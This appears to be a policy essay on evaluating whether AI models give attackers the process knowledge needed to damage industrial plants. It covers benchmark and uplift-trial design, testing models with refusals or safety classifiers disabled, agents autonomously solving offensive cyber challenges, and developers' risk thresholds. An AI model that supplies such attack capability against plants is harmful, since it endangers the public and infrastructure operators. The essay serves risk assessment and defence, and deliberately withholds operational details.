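Many published papers describe the Tennessee Eastman process and the Singapore water testbed. The four connected tanks in PLCBench are also a well-known laboratory process, which Karl Henrik Johansson described in 2000. A model that remembered such a plant could succeed without any documents, and anyone reading the ablation results would credit it with filling a gap that its training had already filled. Familiarity is not always enough, though, since the four tanks were the hardest process for PLCBench's weaker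 models.

Wang and colleagues looked for contamination in their benchmark of industrial knowledge by comparing 188,719 written answers from models with the public passages from which the questions came. On average, 0.09 per cent of the short strings of words or characters in a model's answer also appeared in the source passage, compared with 9.6 per cent for the reference answers. So the models were not reciting the passages. But the check can't detect a model that remembers the content and paraphrases it, which is more worrying for a test of understanding.

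An invented plant avoids most of this problem, as long as process engineers confirm that it could work and nobody publishes it. Testers can also estimate the effect of familiarity by testing both engineers and a model on a famous plant and an invented one of similar size and difficulty. If the engineers do equally well on both and the model does much better on the famous one, memory probably explains much of the difference.

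The invented plant should differ from a textbook plant in a few important ways. If its tanks, alarms and pumps are all where one would expect, a model can succeed with general process knowledge alone, and the test won't measure its ability to learn the facts of a specific site.

### Getting the best out of the model

In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The result therefore reflects both the models' knowledge and their refusals. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Both approaches are reasonable. Testing a model that doesn't refuse measures how much knowledge there is to protect, while testing the released product measures how much of it users can still get.

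Testing both versions against a group without a model would take 186 specialists, 62 in each group. Giving people only the version that doesn't refuse, and testing the released product with automated attempts, would take fewer specialists. But it would miss how people respond to refusals, since they often rephrase the request, as the RAND participants did.

How people use a model can matter as much as which model they have. In the biology trial, four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image, even though all had received four hours of training. One practitioner interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) expected little uplift for people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another said trials mostly measure how well people use a model today, whereas a company deciding on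 a release wants to know how well they will use it in a few years.

RAND's follow-up shows how quickly a result can become outdated. In the original trial, people with chatbots from August 2025 had eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than 20 dollars, with only occasional human help when a process hung. Because the models were both newer and working as agents, we can't tell how much each change contributed. But the trial with people clearly did not set an upper limit on what AI could do. Testers should run the strongest available agent alone on the same plants, and run it again shortly before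 they publish.

The model must also stay the same during a trial. Participants in the biology trial received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that a public model began refusing more often while his team was still designing its experiment. Developers can solve this by giving testers access to a fixed version.

Deciding what the comparison group may use is just as important. Most people now have AI in their search engine, and Paskov and colleagues report that cheating is a particular worry when the comparison group has internet access. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' laptops and on the network. At the end, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using them occasionally, but excluding those four didn't change any conclusion. A comparison group without AI suits a regulator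 who wants to know what AI contributes overall, but a company that wants to know what its new model adds should compare it with models anyone can already download.

Both groups should also work at the same time. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes two-day experiments in which people broke into a small company's simulated network. Researchers logged what they did to learn whether triggers planted in the network changed their behaviour. One control group worked in November and December 2024, and the group it was compared with worked in February and March 2025. The gap may not matter much for that purpose, but in a trial of AI, the later group would have new models and habits that the earlier group lacked.

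### Scoring and the price of failure

Assessors who know which group had the model may judge that group's work more kindly or more harshly. Hong and colleagues guarded against this by having two coordinators collect and mix both groups' samples before assessment, and the assessors saw only code numbers. In a control-system trial, most of the scoring can come from records of the simulated process, as in PLCBench. Engineers still have to judge written plans, and they should not know who produced them or be selling a product that the result would promote.

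Participants in the biology trial could try each task as often as they liked, and a failed attempt set PLCBench's agents back little. Both designs favour trial and error over understanding, so a test of process comprehension should penalise mistakes. One option is to end the attempt at the first trip, as a shutdown at a real plant often would. A milder option is to let the plant restart after a long delay and allow each participant three trips in all. Reporting success before the first alarm, before the first trip and with unlimited attempts would show how much of a model's success depends on retrying without penalty.

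Sperisen and colleagues go further and call for tests with active defenders who can notice and counter an attack. They concede that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. For a process test, a cheap substitute would be an operator who follows a written procedure, such as checking the tank within five minutes of an alarm. The procedure would be the same for everyone, whereas a human defender's attention would vary.

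According to *STREAM*, incentives may dramatically affect participants' performance, but bonuses also give people a motive to break the rules. A bonus for success, less a deduction for each trip, would encourage care. *Helpful or Harmful?* paid its participants a fixed fee, which removes the motive to cheat but gives them no reason to avoid a trip.

Finally, testers have to restore the plant between attempts. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had made earlier on the same system. In a process test, a setting that an earlier participant changed could point the next one to the tag that matters. Zhou and colleagues reset the controller and the process before every run, and started only if a check after the reset passed.

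### Handling the tests safely

An uplift trial carries a risk that a benchmark doesn't, because if the model works, it gives process training to skilled intruders who lacked it. What they learn about the site is useless elsewhere because the plant is fictional, but they keep the general engineering knowledge. Testers can recruit people whose employers already trust them with real plants. They can also restrict the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to supervised rooms and the testers' own computers, much as Hong and colleagues allowed access only on study devices during study hours. The chat logs need protection too, because they contain the model's most useful answers.

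Proxy tasks carry less risk than a trial with people, so there is good reason to run them first and use a trial only for the questions they leave open. A high score would justify the expense of a trial, but a low score would not rule out uplift, because a specialist who knows which questions to ask may get more from a model than it produces alone.

Equipment for the hands-on tests should have no route to a working plant. Zhou and colleagues used their own controllers on an isolated network. Keeping the tasks private protects against misuse and keeps them out of future training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. One practitioner complained that developers' summaries often don't say whether participants had a day or a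 week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent group inspect all the tasks under confidentiality and to publish one retired task.

Testers can publish results more widely than the tasks if they report the stages participants reached and not the methods they used. Readers need to know how many people in each group reached each stage, how long they had, which model version they used, what the comparison group could use, how the testers established that participants lacked process training, and how large a difference the trial could have detected. None of this information explains how to damage a plant. Testers can leave out the value that a participant changed, the order in which they changed things and the full record of a successful attempt, because these details would show others how to damage a plant and add nothing to an estimate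 of uplift.

Zhou and colleagues similarly plan to release their framework, process models, scoring rules and the outcome of every run, but to withhold working attack scripts, exact sequences of successful commands and complete records of successful attempts against real controllers. They make an exception for a version that runs entirely in software. Publishing this material lets other researchers check the method, but the processes will then be public model plants, so high scores on them will mean less each year.

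Someone other than the researchers should decide what to publish. For the study by Hong and colleagues, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on the board. For a control-system trial, the board should include process engineers, since a security specialist might not recognise that a harmless-looking number in a results table reveals how a plant fails.

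## What would a test score say about a real plant?

An AI agent that held simulated plants in a harmful state in 80 per cent of its attempts, about the rate GPT 5.5 reached in PLCBench, could have a 2 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of breaking something at a real chemical works. The score measures success under conditions the testers chose, while P(damage | control), the last factor of the formula, depends on conditions at the plant.

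### Why a high score can overstate the danger

Cary and Cebul describe a destructive attack as having two parts, manipulating the process and keeping the staff from responding in time. PLCBench tested only the first part, and made it easier than it would be at a working plant. Zhou and colleagues used simplified simulations with one controller each, named the harmful state, and reset the simulated plant after every run.

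Real plants also have protections that can't be reached through a network, such as relief valves and overflow pipes. A simulated plant has these only if somebody programmed them in.

Because plants differ so much, a good average score on twelve invented plants is weak evidence of performance on another plant. Cary and Cebul make an exception for ready-made kits, such as swimming pool controls, and a test on one of those should predict performance on real systems of the same kind much better.

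An assessor can turn these objections into a series of discounts. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that everything above it has already happened.

| Step | Chemical works | Small waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the harmful state in the test | 80% | 80% |
| The real plant has a similar state that its controls can reach | 50% | 90% |
| The agent picks that state without being given it | 50% | 90% |
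| No operator or trip intervenes in time | 40% | 80% |
| The state lasts long enough to break something | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of damage | 2.4% | 26% |

The same score gives probabilities that differ tenfold between the two plants. The calculation is weak because nobody has measured the four discounts. An assessor who is too optimistic by a factor of two in each would be wrong by a factor of 16 overall, so anyone who converts a score into a probability should publish the discounts too.

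Testers could measure the effect of some features that a simulation leaves out by repeating the simulated attempts on a training rig with real pumps, a relief valve and an operator on duty. If an agent succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts in the simulation and 20 per cent on the rig, those features together would have cut its success rate by three quarters.

### Why a low score can understate it

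Many of the failures in PLCBench happened because the agents had to work out unfamiliar controllers without documents. A real intruder might bring stolen files and a working tool for the controller. Some models also refused to take part, but an attacker may find one that doesn't refuse.

A test's rules can also hold an agent back. Zhou and colleagues had good reasons to bar their agents from reprogramming the controllers, but the attackers at the Israeli food producer destroyed its compressors by reprogramming controllers.

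A test score also depends on how many tokens (fragments of words) the model is allowed to use. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time, and that this understates what they can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its longer simulated attacks, and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that. One of the longer attacks, Cooling Tower, has an industrial target. No model had solved it until a newer saved version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. An assessor who tested only the older version would have reported that Claude Mythos Preview failed.

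AISI also warns against reading too much into success. Its simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access, so the results don't show how well these abilities would work against defended systems.

A test score is therefore hard to use as a limit when the test is easier than a real attack in some respects and harder in others. If a test is easier in every respect, failure suggests the model would also fail at a real plant, because a model that can't overfill an unguarded tank is unlikely to overfill a guarded one. Success on a test that is harder in every respect suggests the model would probably succeed at a real plant too. PLCBench is easier in having no operators and a named goal, but harder in having no documents and unfamiliar protocols, so its 31 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower bound on success at a real plant. Supplying the documents and a simple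 interface while leaving the plant unguarded would make the test easier than a real attack in nearly every respect, and a model's failure would then be reassuring.

### Who gains from the knowledge

States gain the least per attack because they can already hire process engineers. The people behind Stuxnet evidently had some. A model could still save them time. Cary and Cebul report that attackers have stayed on a target for as long as seven months before striking. A team that could study a plant in three months instead of six could prepare for twice as many plants a year, even if each attack was no more likely to succeed.

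A model might also help states avoid blunders, some of which don't come from poor process comprehension. A version of Havex reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown at a plant by accident in 2014. Cary and Cebul also blame Triton's failure on badly written code. A model that programs well would help avoid coding errors like that even if it knew no chemistry.

Ransomware gangs often have network access, but they want money, and the cases of 2026 show that they can stop a factory by attacking its office computers. Process knowledge would mainly help a gang that threatened to break machinery and had to prove that it could. A dismissed operator may know about the sticking switch but not how to get into the network, so he would gain more from a model's hacking skill than from its process knowledge.

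Hacktivists are the group to worry about most because they have access to badly protected plants, want visible effects and seldom have engineers. But how much they would gain from better process comprehension varies by target. At a small waterworks they may burst a pipe by luck, and at a refinery they are unlikely to get control. They would gain most at plants that are easy to enter but take some understanding to damage, possibly including the food producer's refrigeration system.

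However, the reported state links behind the Danish and Israeli attacks suggest that the line between hacktivists and states is blurred. A state that wants such a group to destroy machinery can lend it an engineer. A model therefore makes the most difference to groups that have no sponsor, or whose sponsor doesn't think they are worth an engineer's time.

### From 2 to 10 per cent

Suppose that a model raises P(damage | control) from 2 to 10 per cent for some group of attackers. The expected number of damaging attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the three factors of the formula. With invented figures for two kinds of target:

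| | Guarded chemical plants | Small waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of access | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of control, given access | 10% | 50% |
| Attackers who gain control | 1 | 200 |
| Damaging attacks if 2% then succeed | 0.02 | 4 |
| Damaging attacks if 10% then succeed | 0.1 | 20 |

The risk rises fivefold in both columns. The chemical plants would have one damaging attack every ten years instead of every fifty, while the waterworks would have 16 more every year. The two results differ only because of how many attackers reach the controls, which no test of process comprehension measures. The figure of 200 is plausible, given that attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems in July 2026, though that count may include failed intrusions.

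Chemical plants may be the greater worry even though waterworks would see more extra attacks. If a damaging attack costs $50,000 at a waterworks and $100 million at a chemical plant, the 16 extra attacks a year on waterworks would cost $800,000, while an average of 0.08 extra attacks a year on chemical plants would cost $8 million.

The example assumes that the model helps equally at both kinds of plant. It would probably help more with standard equipment, which would widen the gap in the number of attacks. The number of attempts might also change, since other attackers copy methods that work.

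A model that knows how plants work will probably also be good at hacking, and the effects of the two abilities multiply. Suppose the same model doubles the number of attackers who gain control of waterworks, from 200 to 400. That alone adds four damaging attacks a year, and better process knowledge alone adds 16. Together they add 36, because 10 per cent of 400 is 40, up from four. A developer who tested the two abilities separately and added the results would miss almost half of the increase.

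Defenders can also benefit from the multiplication. If utilities take half of the exposed controllers off the internet, and attackers don't find another way in, the 20 damaging attacks fall to about 10, regardless of how much the model knows about pumps.

### What the developers' thresholds cover

AI developers publish safety frameworks that name the capability levels at which they promise stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to map how attackers could misuse a model and to look for bottlenecks where AI would help them significantly. Process comprehension is an obvious candidate, but none of the three frameworks below sets a threshold for it.

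| Developer | Cyber threshold | Physical damage or process knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels, based on automating attacks and finding software flaws | Industrial systems appear only as an example of possible harm |
| Anthropic | None in its table of thresholds | None for plants, but a similar idea for chemical and biological weapons |
| Google | One level, based on added expected harm from cyberattacks | Not mentioned, though severe physical harm could count |

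OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

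On a generous reading, High could include process comprehension. If lack of that knowledge keeps groups from attacking many plants, a model that supplies it removes a bottleneck to scaling, and the word "including" before the two examples suggests that OpenAI didn't mean them to be exhaustive. But a developer that tests only for the two examples would not detect this ability. A later OpenAI blog post comes closer to covering it, describing High as significant help with "industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects". That description is still about intrusion, though, so a model could qualify without supplying any process comprehension.

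OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The second of its three cyber tiers closely follows the High level but specifies "small organizations" as the beneficiaries. That fits the idea that groups without engineers gain most, though the tier still describes the scale of hacking as the bottleneck.

The two documents also measure harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The ruined compressors fall far below both thresholds. So would 16 burst pipes a year, and because the lower threshold applies to single incidents, the damage from separate bursts would not be added together.

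OpenAI bases its decisions on automated tests with pass marks set in advance. If the results leave doubt, it can add deeper checks, such as attacks by human experts or outside evaluations. An internal group then judges all the evidence. In practice, expert judgement can be decisive. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), internal tests and expert assessments of its model Astra led the company to conclude it could not rule out the Critical level.

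OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November the company rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, and the definition of that level in The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* still matches the 2025 wording. The results listed in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* all concern software, including 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Such a rating gives a plant owner reason to expect more intruders but no information about what they could do with a pump.

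Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons nevertheless rests on the same reasoning as the bottleneck claim. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

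A developer could write a similar threshold for industrial plants, but it would need different wording. Process engineers are not scarce in Anthropic's sense, because every chemical company employs them. Attackers are short of engineers willing to help and people who know the particular site. To make the threshold useful, the developer would need to base it on whether a model can stand in for a willing engineer, and specify whether the attacker also has the plant's files.

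Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. This approach allows many kinds of evidence, including trials with people, but makes it hard for outsiders to know what result would change the company's conclusion.

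Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one cyber level. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. Expected harm is also the quantity in the worked example, so process knowledge could count towards this level if it raised the last factor enough. The definition doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe or which attackers it covers, whereas Google's equivalent level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons names "low to medium resourced actors".

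Google uses early-warning tests, expert assessments and alert thresholds that a model should reach before the level itself to judge whether the model is near that level. Once a model reaches the level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case may include evidence of how often similar attacks have happened. Few attacks that caused physical damage are on record, partly because victims may mistake an attack for a fault, so a low count is weak evidence that the risk is low.

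Google also recommends only moderately strict security against theft of a model at this level, partly because defenders could respond with automated protection. That reasoning may hold for browsers, which update themselves, but it is less convincing for plants, some of which still run controllers that store data in a way Siemens designed in the 1990s.

### What would justify a verdict

An assessor would need an uplift trial to conclude that a model removes the bottleneck. In that trial, people without process training would have to do about as well with the model as engineers did without it, on plants with operators and working trips. If the success rates were 2 and 10 per cent, the trial would need about 137 people in each group by the power formula given earlier, which helps explain why nobody has published one.

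A real attack could provide more direct evidence. If an attacker broke a machine and left behind AI-written scripts like those from Monterrey, investigators could check whether the model had explained the physical process or only written the code. A case where the model had explained the process would show that a model can supply the knowledge an attacker lacks, but not how often it does.

Assessors could conclude that a model does not remove the bottleneck only if it failed an easy test. They would use a version that doesn't refuse, give it documents and working tools, and leave the plant undefended. If the model fails all of n independent attempts, its true success rate is below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty failures, each on a different plant, would rule out a rate above roughly 10 per cent, and 150 would rule out one above 2 per cent. Assessors would also have to repeat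 the test with people using the model.

A finding that a model lacks process comprehension would not hold for long. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. Nobody has measured the equivalent for process tasks. A statement that a model lacks this ability should therefore give the date, the model version and the tools it had. OpenAI similarly treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound.

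OpenAI's phrase about Astra, "cannot rule out", falls between the two verdicts. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold on that basis, even without direct evidence that they had. This is sensible when deciding on safeguards, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack, but the phrase is a poor guide for a plant's owner because it could describe a 2 per cent chance of damage or a 26 per cent one.

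Published tests show at most that an assessor cannot rule out a model removing the process comprehension bottleneck, and only for small or standard plants. An assessor making a stronger claim should name the type of plant, because a model could remove the bottleneck for supermarket refrigeration long before it did so for a vinyl acetate factory.
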